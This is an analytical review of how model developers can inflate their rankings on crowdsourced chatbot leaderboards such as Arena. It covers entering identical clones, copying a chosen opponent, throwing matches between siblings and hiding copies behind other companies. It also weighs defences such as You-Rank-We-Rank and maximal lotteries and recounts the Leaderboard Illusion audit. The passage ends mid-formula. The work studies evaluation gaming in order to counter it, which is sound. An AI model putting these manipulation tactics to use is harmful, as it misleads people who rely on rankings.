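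A developer gives each leaderboard a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and its payoff is the total weight of the leaderboards that one of its entries tops. If it puts 0.7 on the overall ranking and 0.3 on the ranking of open-weight models, winning only the open-weight ranking gives it a payoff of 0.3. Second place adds nothing, and a copy that does badly doesn't reduce the payoff. With a single leaderboard, the developer is equivalent to a coalition in tournament theory. Having several leaderboards explains why companies enter models that can't win overall. OpenAI, for example, entered the open-weight models it had released in August 2025, although its closed flagship models were clearly stronger.

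### An extra draw and an extra opponent

Hays and colleagues separate two effects of a copy. The first, which they call the "lottery ticket" effect, is that each copy gives its owner another chance of a lucky score. As before, the standard error of a score is about $2/\sqrt{sm}$ in a field of $m$ roughly equal models. On a normal approximation, the better of two copies will score on average 0.56 standard errors above their true score, the best of three 0.85, and the best of six 1.27.

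The copy is also a new opponent for everybody else, which shifts all the fitted scores. This "new competitor" effect can help or hurt the owner, but it is small. If voters fit the Bradley-Terry model, each existing entry wins on average exactly as many votes against the copy as its true score predicts, so the copy doesn't push any score systematically up or down. Only luck remains. The number of wins in $s$ votes typically differs from its expected value by about $\sqrt{s}/2$, and each extra win is worth $4/(sm)$, so a typical shift is

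$$\frac{\sqrt{s}}{2} \times \frac{4}{sm} = \frac{2}{m\sqrt{s}}.$$

This shrinks as $1/\sqrt{s}$, the rate Hays and colleagues give. With 427 models and 100 votes per pair, it is less than a tenth of a point on Arena's scale.

More votes are not enough to make the effect negligible, though. The standard error of the scores also shrinks as $1/\sqrt{s}$, so the shift is always about $1/\sqrt{m}$ of a standard error, however many votes the operator collects. It takes a large field to make it unimportant. The formal result therefore has two terms. Adding one entry changes any existing entry's chance of finishing first by at most

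$$\frac{C}{\sqrt{m}} + \frac{C_m}{\sqrt{s}},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $C_m$ depends on the number of models. The second term covers the error from treating vote counts as normally distributed. In the proof, $C_m$ grows as $m^{3/4}$. For 427 models and 100 votes per pair, $m^{3/4}/\sqrt{s}$ is about 9, and no probability can change by more than 1 anyway. Unless the constant in front is very small, the bound is therefore no help for an arena of that size, even if the real effect is tiny.

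### When another copy pays

The main theorem gives conditions under which a developer gains from one more copy of a model:

- The model has a real chance of finishing first on some leaderboards.
- There is also a real chance that a rival finishes first on them.
- Those leaderboards matter to the developer.
- There are enough models in the field and enough votes per pair.

So copying doesn't help a hopeless model, or a developer that is already certain to win. Both chances must be at least $\delta$, and the leaderboards must have a total weight of at least $\varepsilon$. The smaller $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are, the more models and votes the theorem requires. As stated, the theorem has one vote threshold for every large field, but because $C_m$ grows with the field, the proof only covers cases where the number of votes per pair also grows, roughly as $m^{3/2}$.

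Let $A$ be the event that one of the developer's existing entries finishes above all outsiders, and $B$ the event that the new copy does. The developer wins if either happens, so the copy adds $P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B)$ to its chance of winning. If the two events were independent, this would be $P(B)\,(1 - P(A))$, which is at least $\delta^2$. Over all the leaderboards that matter, the copy would then add at least $\varepsilon\delta^2$ to the payoff, and with enough models and votes the new-competitor effect is smaller than that.

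Hays and colleagues argue that $A$ and $B$ coincide at most as often as independent events would. This is true if the votes on all other pairs are held fixed, because the copy and the originals then only take votes from each other, but it stops being true once those other votes vary. When the outsiders do badly by chance, all of the developer's entries are more likely to finish above them. Suppose there are two copies and one outsider, all equally good. Each copy finishes above the outsider half the time, so if these events were independent, both copies would finish above it a quarter of the time. They actually do so a third of the time.

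The theorem's conclusion probably still holds despite this mistake. Random variation moves all the scores by similar amounts, so the new copy should still have a fair chance of winning when the older entries fail. The error in the gain is also small in a large field. With 20 equally good models from 20 developers, the independence formula gives a gain of 4.75 percentage points for the first extra copy, while the true gain is 4.5.

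Equal models also show how far a developer could take this. Suppose that $n$ developers have one model each, all equally good. Each wins with a chance of $1/n$. If one of them enters $k$ copies, including the original, its chance becomes

$$\frac{k}{k + n - 1}.$$

| Copies entered by one developer | Chance of first place, 10 developers | Chance of first place, 100 developers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
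| 2 | 18% | 2% |
| 5 | 36% | 5% |
| 10 | 53% | 9% |
| 50 | 85% | 34% |
| 100 | 92% | 50% |

The developer needs as many entries as all its rivals combined to have an even chance. Any rule that treats all entries alike, including a random bracket, gives the same figures. An operator that wants better protection has to use some information about ownership. Hays and colleagues propose doing this by asking developers to rank their own models.

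The rivals can copy their models too. If all ten developers enter five copies each, every developer is back to a 10% chance and has gained nothing, but the leaderboard now has 50 entries, and the number of pairs rises from 45 to 1,225. If the number of voters stays the same, each pair gets about one twenty-seventh as many votes and the standard errors more than double, which makes everyone's ranking less reliable.

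More votes don't change the table, because no amount of data can separate models that are exactly equal. When the models differ, more votes reduce the gain from entering copies. Suppose a developer's model is truly 3 points behind a single rival, with everyone else far behind, and the scores have a standard error of 1.7 points, as they would with 427 evenly matched models and 100 votes per pair. One entry then finishes first about 10% of the time and two copies about 17%. With 400 votes per pair, the figures fall to about 0.6% and 1.1%. The second copy still nearly doubles the developer's chance, but it adds only about half a percentage point.

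### How many places a copy gains

Hays and colleagues also simulated copying with data from Arena. They treated the published scores from the site's largest arenas on 1 January 2026 as the true scores. They added between one and five clones of one model at a time and drew artificial votes for every pair from the Bradley-Terry formula. Each pair received as many votes as the average pair in that arena. After refitting the scores, they compared the rank of the model's best copy with the model's rank in a simulation without clones.

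Copying raised the average rank in every arena tested. Some models rose seven or more places with a single clone. Each additional clone brought a little less gain than the one before, which fits the averages above, where the first clone adds 0.56 standard errors to the best score and the second adds 0.28.

The gains were largest in the Coding, Expert and Multiturn (conversations with several turns) arenas, which all had fewer than 30 votes per pair. In those arenas, one clone of the right model gained about eight places on average over repeated simulations. The gains were much smaller in the main Text arena, which had more votes per pair.

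The gains also depended on how crowded the ranking was around the model. With 300 evenly matched models and 30 votes per pair, the standard error is about 3.7 points, so one clone raises the best score by about 2 points and five clones raise it by nearly 5. This moves the model up several places only if several rivals are within those few points. The models that gained most were in such clusters, while the best and worst models gained almost nothing.

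Leading developers can still have a reason to enter copies. The theorem is about the chance of winning, while the simulations measure places gained, and near the top a copy can improve the first much more noticeably than the second. A model that never finishes below third can't gain more than two places, however much its chance of winning improves. In the example with the rival 3 points ahead, a second copy raises the chance of first place from 10% to 17%, but the average gain is only 0.07 places.

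The simulations can't show what would happen if a developer really entered extra copies. Hays and colleagues submitted nothing to Arena, although Singh and colleagues did submit identical copies. The simulations treat the published scores as exact. Those scores contain some luck, which spreads them out, so the true scores are probably closer together and the gains from copying somewhat larger. But a lucky copy would gain less if the operator let models with overlapping margins of error share a rank, as Arena once did. The simulations also enter all the copies at once, while a real developer could enter them one at a time and stop as soon as one did well.

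Real voters don't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly either. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that, between versions of one model, the log-odds of the stronger version winning were 1.37 times what the scores predicted. For example, the larger version of Llama 3 won 64.7% of its non-tied votes against the smaller one, while results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. Ties were also more common between versions of one model (44% of votes) than between unrelated models (35%).

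This misfit matters little for copying, because exact copies have no difference in quality for voters to exaggerate. And if a model wins 4.4 percentage points more often than predicted against one sibling in a field of 427, its score rises by less than a tenth of a point. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for the effect, the order of the leaderboard barely changed.

### Copies when voters disagree

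Adding a copy can also change the ranking without any luck, if voters have different preferences. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) studies this for systems that learn from human votes which chatbot answers to reward. These systems usually fit Bradley-Terry scores, as arenas do. The paper proves that even when the recorded win rates are exactly right, adding a copy of one alternative can change the scores of the others and their order.

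For example, suppose Ash wins 70% of its votes against Birch, Birch wins 70% against Cedar, and Cedar wins 70% against Ash. Each wins half its votes overall, so the three are tied. Ash's owner then adds two copies of Birch, for three in total. The owner can do this if it also owns Birch or if Birch's weights are open.

| Model | Against Ash | Against each Birch | Against Cedar | Votes won with one Birch | Votes won with three Birches |
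|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | – | 70% | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| Each Birch | 30% | 50% | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Cedar | 70% | 30% | – | 50% | 40% |

Ash now leads without any thrown matches or luck, because it plays three times as many matches against the opponent it beats. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model puts Ash about 57 points ahead of each Birch and 113 ahead of Cedar. The 57-point lead is roughly the gap between first and twentieth place that Hays and colleagues reported for Arena.

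Voters with fixed rankings can produce a circle like this. If a third of users rank the models Ash, Birch, Cedar, another third Birch, Cedar, Ash, and the rest Cedar, Ash, Birch, then each model beats the next by two to one. An even circle can't be more lopsided than that if voters have fixed rankings. Each ranking can agree with at most two of the three results (Ash above Birch, Birch above Cedar and Cedar above Ash), so the three win rates can't add up to more than 200%. In the 70–30 example they add up to 210%. In the two-to-one circle with three Birches, Ash wins 58% of its votes, each Birch 50% and Cedar 42%, which is almost the same result as in the 70–30 example.

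Procaccia and colleagues give an example in which preferences are less evenly divided. Of the voters, 40% prefer Ash, then Birch, then Cedar (as the models are called here); 30% prefer Cedar, Ash, Birch; and 30% prefer Birch, Cedar, Ash. Voters are not perfectly consistent, and Ash beats Birch 64% of the time, Birch beats Cedar 64% and Cedar beats Ash 55%. Ash ranks first. Adding one copy of Cedar moves Birch ahead of Ash, because Birch beats Cedar more often than Ash does. Cedar stays last. A developer that wants to help its best model may therefore do better by copying a different one.

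More votes can't cure this. Suppose that Ash wins a share $p$ of its votes against Birch, while the fitted scores predict a share $q$. Each further copy of Birch gives Ash $(p-q)s$ more wins than its score predicts. Since each extra win is worth $4/(sm)$, Ash's score rises by about

$$(p - q)\,s \times \frac{4}{sm} = \frac{4(p-q)}{m},$$

and the number of votes cancels out. For the two extra Birches this gives 56 points, close to the exact 57. If voters fit the Bradley-Terry model, $p$ and $q$ are equal and only the luck effect is left.

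Extra copies have much less effect in a larger field. If a model does 5 percentage points better than predicted against some opponent, adding ten copies of that opponent raises the model's score by about 5 points in a field of 55 models, but by less than 1 point in a field of 427.

It is harder to say how much Arena's voters differ. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) argues that people want different things from chatbots, such as safety or warmth, so a single scale of quality may not fit them all. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) fitted a separate ranking to each of 115 active Arena users and found that these rankings had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the overall Bradley-Terry ranking, where 1 would be perfect agreement. However, each user's votes cover few of the possible pairs of models, and chance alone could push such a correlation towards zero. Elo ratings based on the same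 users' votes also agreed much better with the overall ranking, which suggests that the low correlation is partly due to the method.

Splitting voters into large groups avoids most of this problem. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divided Arena votes by prompt language. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest model on the combined votes but fell clearly short in some languages. The mixture that did best in its worst language combined four models from four developers.

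### Copying the right opponent on real votes

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested this kind of copying on about 100,000 real Arena votes covering 55 models. For each target model, they searched for the opponent whose copies would help it most, added as many as ten copies of that opponent and refitted the ranking. Finding the best opponent for each of the 55 models takes less than five minutes in total on one processor.

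Targets rose by 2.7 places on average, and most gains were between one and seven places. One model rose from 19th to 4th. As in the simulations by Hays and colleagues, targets just below a cluster of slightly better models were the easiest to move up.

These gains probably overstate what real submissions would achieve. Fleisig and colleagues gave each copy the same recorded battles as the original, so any luck in those battles counted up to eleven times. Each pair averaged about 70 votes, so a recorded win rate can easily be off by 6 percentage points, and a search for the most helpful opponent will tend to pick one that the target was lucky against. Real copies would collect new votes, so that luck wouldn't carry over. Fleisig and colleagues didn't test the method on a live site, for ethical reasons, and they expect that changing the rankings on larger leaderboards would take more copies.

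Models already on the leaderboard affect each other's ranks in the same way, whether or not anyone intends it. Fleisig and colleagues removed one family of models at a time and found that a family's presence could move an unrelated model by one to four places. Families could also help their own members. For example, the other Claude models raised Claude 3 Sonnet by two places. Some of this is noise, because removing the same number of random battles also changes ranks. But for 38% of models, adding or removing one other model raised their rank by more than random removals could.

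### Rules that ignore copies

An operator that could recognise copies could give them less weight. Procaccia and colleagues weight each alternative by how different it is from the others, so a group of near-copies counts about as much as one alternative. In the circle, each of the three Birches would get a third of the usual weight, and Ash, Birch and Cedar would be tied again. In an experiment where a language model wrote and judged descriptions of Paris, adding near-copies changed the favourite topic from romance to art under the standard method but had little effect under the weighted one. On an arena, however, the operator may have no access to a model's parameters, and Hays and colleagues point out that a developer could alter its copies slightly to avoid detection.

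Fleisig and colleagues propose giving more weight to wins by highly ranked models, which doesn't require recognising copies. In their tests, this reduced the largest gain from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.74 places to 2.81.

A maximal lottery makes the ranking itself immune to exact copies. It gives each model a probability, like the linear-programming rule that tournament theorists used against large coalitions, but it works from vote margins instead of wins and defeats. In the circle, Ash, Birch and Cedar each get a probability of one third. If the owner of Ash adds copies of Birch, Birch and its copies share Birch's third, and Ash still gets one third.

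*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of protection against copies to contests with more than two players. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which 1,000 nearly identical hostile prompts skewed Elo ratings more and more, while a clone-invariant rating got worse only gradually.

Maximal lotteries have drawbacks for an arena. They produce a set of probabilities instead of a ranking, and Khalaf and colleagues show that a small change in the mix of voters can shift those probabilities sharply. Their immunity to copies holds only if a copy's recorded results are the same as the original's or worse. Identical models that collect separate votes will rarely have identical records, so a developer could still enter several copies and hope that one does better by chance.

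## A ranking rule that asks developers to rank their own models

Hays and colleagues propose a rule that removes most of the gain from copies, even if the operator can't tell which entries are copies. They call it You-Rank-We-Rank, and it works as follows:

1. Each developer lists all its entries, copies included, from best to worst.
2. The operator collects votes and fits Bradley-Terry scores as usual.
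3. The operator goes down each developer's list and cuts every model's score to the lowest score reached so far, counting the model's own.

If $\hat{R}_j$ is the fitted score of model $j$, its corrected score is

$$\check{R}_j = \min\{\hat{R}_k : k = j, \text{ or } k \text{ is a sibling higher on the developer's list}\}.$$

The operator ranks all models by corrected score, and siblings with equal scores keep their developer's order.

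Suppose a developer enters two copies of Ash and lists Ash 1 above Ash 2. The only rival is Birch. All three are equally good, but luck spreads their fitted scores:

| | Ash 1 | Ash 2 | Birch | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash 1 is lucky: fitted scores | 1,503 | 1,497 | 1,500 | Ash 1 |
| Ash 1 is lucky: corrected scores | 1,503 | 1,497 | 1,500 | Ash 1 |
| Ash 2 is lucky: fitted scores | 1,497 | 1,503 | 1,500 | Ash 2 |
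| Ash 2 is lucky: corrected scores | 1,497 | 1,497 | 1,500 | Birch |

The developer wins in both cases under the usual rule, but under the new rule it wins only if the lucky copy is the one it named first, and it had to name that copy before anyone voted.

No model can end up above the one its developer ranks first, so the developer's best corrected score is that model's fitted score. With two copies, the developer gets the better of two draws half the time and the worse the other half, which is the same as getting one draw. In the example, the developer's chance of first place is two-thirds under the usual rule and one half under the new rule, the same as with a single entry. If one of ten equally good developers enters ten copies, the new rule lowers its chance from 53% to 10%.

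The cut applies to all siblings, since the operator doesn't know which are copies. On a leaderboard of all models, a developer can therefore take first place only with the model it listed first. Only one of Google's three models at the top of Arena's November leaderboard could have led under this rule. A developer with two different models of equal quality loses a second chance at first place that it arguably deserved.

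### What the theorem promises

Submitting exactly one copy of each model is provably close to the best a developer can do. For any small $\varepsilon$, if there are enough models and enough votes per pair, no other choice of copies raises the developer's payoff by more than $\varepsilon$. This holds whatever rivals do and whether or not the developers' lists are correct.

The proof converts any set of entries into one copy of each model, step by step. If a model is missing, the developer adds it at the bottom of its own ranking, where it can't lower the scores of the developer's other models. If a model has several copies, the developer keeps only the highest-ranked one. The removed copies could never have finished above it, so they had no chance of finishing first.

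Each step also adds the small new-competitor effect, so the theorem is only approximate and needs many models and votes. As with the theorem about when copying helps a developer, the bound on this effect is too loose to guarantee anything for an arena of realistic size. The proof also assumes that no developer has more than a fixed number of models.

When developers' lists are correct, the rule can't increase the largest error among the scores. If every fitted score is within 5 points of the true score, the lowest of several fitted scores is within 5 points of the lowest true score. On a correct list, that lowest true score belongs to the model being scored.

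However, the average error can increase because the rule only lowers scores. If a developer has three equally good models, the one it ranks third gets the lowest of their three measured scores, on average 0.85 standard errors too low. Its mean squared error is about 28% higher than without the correction. For the last of ten equally good models, the mean squared error is 2.7 times as high.

### Developers who misreport

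A developer may have a reason to submit a false list if it cares about more than one leaderboard. Hays and colleagues give the example of a developer with a closed model and a slightly weaker open-weight one. Neither can win overall, but the open-weight model could top the open-weight leaderboard. An honest list puts the closed model first, so an unlucky score for the closed model also pulls down the open-weight one.

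A developer can lose a lot by ranking its own models honestly. Suppose the two siblings and one open-weight rival are almost equally good. With the honest list, the developer's open model beats the rival only if both siblings score above the rival, which happens about one third of the time. If the developer puts the open model first, the chance is one half.

More votes reduce this temptation. If the closed model is better, it will eventually score higher, and the developer then loses nothing by ranking its models honestly. Hays and colleagues prove that honesty is approximately optimal once there are enough votes, but they acknowledge that the rule is least needed then, because copies gain little from luck.

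A variant of the rule therefore applies the cut separately on each leaderboard. On the open-weight leaderboard, only open-weight siblings can lower a model's score, so the developer's closed model has no effect there. A developer's chance on each leaderboard then depends on the eligible model it ranks highest, and an honest ranking always puts its best eligible model in that position. With one copy of each model, honest ranking is optimal for any number of votes.

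The drawback is that two models can appear in one order on the full leaderboard and in the opposite order on a filtered one. The operator must also publish every filtered leaderboard itself. A user who reads down the full list to the first cheap model is in effect filtering by price, but without the separate correction the operator would make for that filter.

### Developers who don't know

An honest developer can also rank its own models incorrectly, and even unlimited votes wouldn't correct the error. If Google had listed Gemini 4 Neon first in November, the rule would have cut Google's two higher-scoring models to Neon's 1,512 points, eliminating Gemini 4 Carbon's 15-point lead over Meta's Muse Wonder. If a developer listed its weakest model first, the rule would lower all its other models to that model's score.

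The operator could let developers test their models privately before they submit a ranking. Hays and colleagues argue that this takes few votes, because a developer only has to compare its own models. The operator must collect fresh votes after release so that luck in the private test doesn't carry over.

Ranking sibling models that are nearly equal takes many direct votes. After $n$ votes between two such models, the standard error of their estimated rating gap is about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points. The standard error is about 11 points after 1,000 votes, and reducing it to 3 points takes more than 13,000 votes.

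The other answer is a variant that ignores the developer's list where the votes clearly separate two of its models. A sibling can lower a model's score only if the two models' confidence intervals overlap. Copies have the same true score, so their intervals will nearly always overlap and the reduction still applies to them. With unlimited votes, the final ranking is correct whatever lists the developers submit. The protection against copies weakens by $\alpha$, the chance that at least one interval misses its model's true score.

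A small $\alpha$ requires wide intervals. Hays and colleagues divide $\alpha$ by the number of pairs, so for $\alpha = 5\%$ and a field the size of Arena's, each interval extends about five standard errors in both directions. With 100 votes per pair, that is more than 8 points each way, so two models from the same developer need to be about 17 points apart before the votes override the developer's ranking. In November, Google's three models would have been too close together for that.

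### How the rule did in simulations

Hays and colleagues tested the basic rule in the same simulations they had used for the usual ranking, where copies moved some models up by about eight places. With correct lists, the average gain from copying was close to zero in all the arenas tested, even with five clones. A few models still rose by up to about two places. Most of them were in the middle of the ranking, in crowded parts of arenas with few votes, where a new opponent's effect on the scores matters most.

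A ranking is more accurate here if it puts fewer pairs of models in the wrong order. With correct lists from developers, You-Rank-We-Rank was more accurate than the usual ranking in all six arenas and for every number of clones, often by many tens of pairs. Its advantage grew as developers added clones. So the downward bias in the scores didn't spoil the order, which is what most leaderboard readers look at.

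The researchers then added random errors to the true scores before each developer ranked its models, so that developers could make mistakes. In a field of about 300 models, these errors put between 30 and 400 pairs in the wrong order. The rule was still more accurate than the usual ranking in most settings, and did worse only when the number of misordered pairs was roughly as large as the number of models.

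A tolerance of 300 mistakes is small, because 300 models form 44,850 pairs and 300 is less than 1% of them. If the models were spread evenly over 400 points, developers would make that many mistakes by misjudging each model's score by only 2 or 3 points. Few developers could predict voters' tastes that precisely. Each mistake between models from the same developer with similar scores does little damage, but the simulations suggest that developers need to know about as much as can already be learned from the votes.

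### Authors who rank their own papers

The idea of correcting scores with an owner's own ranking comes from academic peer review. Su (2021), in *You Are the Best Reviewer of Your Own Papers*, proposed it for machine-learning conferences, where one author may submit many papers and the review scores are noisy. Under his Isotonic Mechanism, the author ranks the papers and the organisers look for adjusted scores $r_i$ that respect this ranking and are as close as possible to the reviewers' scores $y_i$. They minimise

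$$\sum_i (y_i - r_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad r_{\text{1st}} \ge r_{\text{2nd}} \ge \cdots \ge r_{\text{last}}.$$

Where scores contradict the ranking, the mechanism replaces them with their average. Su and Su give an example in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* with four papers that received 8, 7, 4 and 3. The author ranks the third paper above the second, so the mechanism gives both 5.5 and leaves the 8 and the 3 unchanged. You-Rank-We-Rank would give the four papers 8, 4, 4 and 3.

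Su proved that averaging never increases the expected total squared error if the ranking is true. He also proved that an author does best by ranking honestly if the author knows the true order, the noise affects all papers alike, and the author's payoff is a sum over papers in which each extra point is worth at least as much as the last. Such an author prefers scores that are spread out, with a few very high ones, but averaging brings scores closer together. The true ranking gives the widest spread on average.

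Averaging would work less well against clones. If a developer enters two copies and the one lower on its list does better, the copy at the top moves up to the average of the two scores. This raises its expected score by 0.28 standard errors, half of what a second copy gains under the usual ranking. Su's theorem doesn't cover this, because it assumes a fixed number of papers. More generally, an extra paper at the bottom of an author's list can only raise the scores of the papers above it, whereas under You-Rank-We-Rank it can't affect them at all. *Rejoinder* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses the worry that authors might generate low-effort papers to raise their other papers' scores. It also discusses authors who might rank a safe paper lower to rescue a borderline one, much as a developer might protect its open-weight model.

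Peer review offers some evidence on how well owners know their own work. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,342 authors who ranked their own submissions to the machine-learning conference ICML. The papers they ranked first scored 4.80 on average and those they ranked last scored 4.50, on a scale from 1 to 10. For 42% of authors, the last-ranked paper scored at least as well as the first-ranked one.

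The reviewers may have been wrong more often than the authors. Su and Su report that over the next 16 months, the papers that authors ranked highest received twice as many citations as those they ranked lowest, and that authors had put 17 of the 22 most-cited papers first. However, those rankings had no consequences, and only 59% of the authors said they would probably give the same ranking if it did.

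ICML first used self-rankings in its live review process in 2026. A large gap between the adjusted score and the reviewers' score only alerted the area chair, who oversees the paper's reviews and could then recruit another reviewer. The chair didn't learn whether the adjusted score was higher or lower. Authors could also decline to rank their papers or declare them all equal, either of which left the scores unchanged. An arena couldn't allow that, because any developer with clones would decline to rank them.

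When a paper has several authors, ICML averages the scores that their separate rankings produce, because this gave the smallest errors in its pilot studies. *An Isotonic Mechanism for Overlapping Ownership* (Guo, Su and colleagues, 2023) shows that this averaging can give co-authors a reason to misreport their rankings. It proposes comparing papers only within groups that have the same authors. An arena would face a similar problem if two companies developed a model together and each also had models of its own.

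### Ways around the rule

The clone-proofness theorem assumes that voters follow the Bradley-Terry model. If preferences form a circle, as in the earlier 70–30 example, the owner of Ash can still gain by adding copies of Birch. If the owner lists Ash first, no sibling can lower its score.

One response is to give up the single score. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* describes a method for choosing a top group of models so that no large share of users would prefer the same model outside it to every model in it. For a group of 20, that share is proven to be at most about 80%, although the method did much better in tests based on Arena data. It needs many votes from each user, roughly in proportion to the size of the group. It is designed to represent users with minority tastes and doesn't directly protect against copies.

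You-Rank-We-Rank also doesn't stop fixed votes between siblings. The operator fits the scores before making any cuts, so if siblings lose on purpose to the model their developer ranked first, that model keeps all the points it gains. To prevent this, You-Rank-We-Rank would have to be combined with a rule that leaves out votes between siblings. The added rule would remove the gain from fixed matches, and You-Rank-We-Rank would still remove most of the gain from extra entries.

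Both depend on knowing who owns each model. A developer that enters a copy through another company gets a second chance at first place, because its ranking of its own models doesn't include that copy. If one of ten equally good developers hid nine copies behind nine front companies, its chance of first place would be back at 53%. The rule also makes hiding copies more attractive, because entering them openly no longer helps.

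Timing may be the most serious problem on a live site. Hays and colleagues point out that a developer could enter clones one at a time, waiting for each score before placing another clone at the top of its list, until one gets a high score by luck. The operator can't simply forbid developers to rank new models above old ones, because new models usually are better. Frequent entries wouldn't stand out either, since Arena added models to at least one of its leaderboards on 17 of the first 26 days of October 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

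### Whether arenas use it

Arena had not adopted You-Rank-We-Rank by late October 2026. Its changelog, which goes back to July 2025, records no self-ranking and no correction for clones, such as Marris and colleagues' clone-invariant rating. Singh and colleagues had suggested simpler remedies in 2025. The Decoder reported that they wanted every tested variant to stay visible and a limit on how many versions a developer could submit at once. LMArena instead said in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it would state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, and would mark retired models more clearly. Arena's policy in October 2026 still set no fixed limit on variants.

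Some of Arena's other rules partly guard against this manipulation. Arena labels the score of a privately tested model "preliminary" until it has enough fresh votes, as Hays and colleagues recommend, and it may retire a model when a newer one in the same series appears. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy of 30 April, opened the leaderboard to any generally available model, but the October version accepts only "first-party foundation models". That should make it harder to enter a copy through another company.

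Arena already uses ownership data in its scores. Since May 2026, it has counted votes from ordinary chats that it turns into battles partway through. It found that models had an advantage in these battles if they came from the same organisation as the model that gave the earlier answers, so it added a term to the Bradley-Terry fit to remove that advantage. Arena therefore has the ownership records that You-Rank-We-Rank needs, and would only have to collect the developers' lists.

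## Live experiments and audits: what developers with several models have done and gained

Proofs, calculations and simulations suggest that a developer can gain by fielding several models. Most evidence of what developers have done comes from one audit, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, and the operator's reply to it.

Singh and colleagues combined about two million recorded battles with snapshots of the leaderboard from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. The records left out private tests because the operator removes those battles before releasing data, so the researchers also ran a script on the site between January and March 2025. The script asked the models to identify themselves in 5,864 battles, about 150 a day. The site's filter discards such battles, and as a further precaution the script voted only for ties.

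### Twenty-seven codenames

The script found 64 codenamed models that the researchers could attribute to ten developers. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and a smaller search of the image-input leaderboard found 16 more Meta models. On the main leaderboard, Google had ten and Amazon had seven. xAI, Alibaba and the start-up Reka had one each, and no academic laboratory had any.

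These counts rely on the models' answers about their own identity, which can be wrong. Two of Nvidia's models called themselves "Llama Nemotron" because Nvidia had built them on Meta's Llama, and some of the operator's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT. Singh and colleagues caught those cases. For seven of Meta's 27 models, whose codenames were identical except for a number, the identification rests on only one to four answers each. The counts could also be too low, because the researchers could not identify the developers of another 14 codenamed models and watched the site for only three months.

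Singh and colleagues suspect that developers were already testing several versions at once in November 2024. An experimental version of Google's Gemini took first place on the 14th, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o overtook it on the 20th, and another experimental Gemini retook the lead on the 21st. They think it unlikely that a developer could lead twice in a week without such testing. This is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial, since Google might have had its next version nearly ready.

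They also argue that only a few favoured developers knew they could test many versions in private. LMArena, as the operator then called itself, rejected this. It said that it had published its testing policy in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that larger laboratories submitted more because they built more. Both accounts could be true if the rule applied to every developer but few knew about it. LMArena's promise to state the rule explicitly in future suggests that the old policy hadn't made it clear.

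Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, a company with its own models on the leaderboard, and they say the study grew out of their experience as submitters. In late 2024 they noticed that one of Cohere's models was appearing in fewer battles than its rivals. They complained to the organisers and learned during those talks that other developers were testing several variants privately. Cohere would gain if its larger rivals lost this option. LMArena was defending its own product, and pointed out that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. According to Singh and colleagues, Cohere first tested models privately for this study, to measure the benefit.

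The list of codenames is the part of the audit least affected by the authors' interests. The authors published the list with the models' answers and invited developers to correct it. In its reply, LMArena disputed the audit's claims about the fairness and effect of private testing, but not the number of Meta's variants.

### Two copies of one model

In March 2025 the researchers submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, one of Cohere's models, without telling the operator they were the same. They then submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release.

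| Models submitted | Higher score | Lower score | Gap in points | Other models ranked between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Vision-8B, identical copies | 1,069 (+19/−23) | 1,052 (+21/−22) | 17 | 4 |
| Aya-Vision-32B, different versions | 1,097 (+29/−25) | 1,059 (+18/−23) | 38 | 9 |

LMArena objected that the researchers had left out the margins of error it had given them. The revised paper includes these margins, which overlap widely for the identical copies. LMArena concluded that the gap was ordinary statistical noise.

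The gap was within the noise, as LMArena said. If these are 95% margins, each copy had a standard error of about 11 points, which implies roughly 1,000 votes. Two identical models with that many votes will be 12 points apart on average, and at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. But a developer that enters two copies and keeps the better one is exploiting that noise, so LMArena's explanation doesn't answer the complaint. The experiment confirms on a live site that a model with only about 1,000 votes can gain or lose several places by luck.

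The effect would be much smaller with more votes. The average model on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026 had about 43,000 votes, and two identical copies with that many votes would typically differ by 2 points.

The margins of the two 32B versions also overlap, but only slightly. Two equally good models would be 38 points apart only about 3% of the time, so one version was probably better at pleasing the site's users. Cohere's internal tests had not clearly shown which was better, since each version did slightly better on different benchmarks. A private test can tell a developer something useful in that case, even if it doesn't intend to game the ranking.

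### Choosing the best of many

The gain from 27 variants is hard to estimate from two copies, so Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average true score of 1,200. They drew artificial votes for each variant and recorded the highest score. With 20 variants, the highest score was about 50 points above the average.

LMArena had objected to a claim of more than 100 points. A summary box in the revised paper still gives about 100 points for ten variants, but the main text and appendix give 50 points for 20. LMArena's more basic complaint was that the researchers had chosen the spread in quality among the variants arbitrarily, and that this choice determines the result. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies a standard deviation in quality of about 27 points. The gap between the two Aya-Vision-32B versions is consistent with that, but one pair is poor evidence, and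 only the developers know how much their variants differ.

If the variants are identical, all that remains is luck. Singh and colleagues put the standard error after 3,000 votes at 6.3 points and estimate the gain from $N$ copies as

$$\sigma_{\text{noise}} \sqrt{2 \ln N},$$

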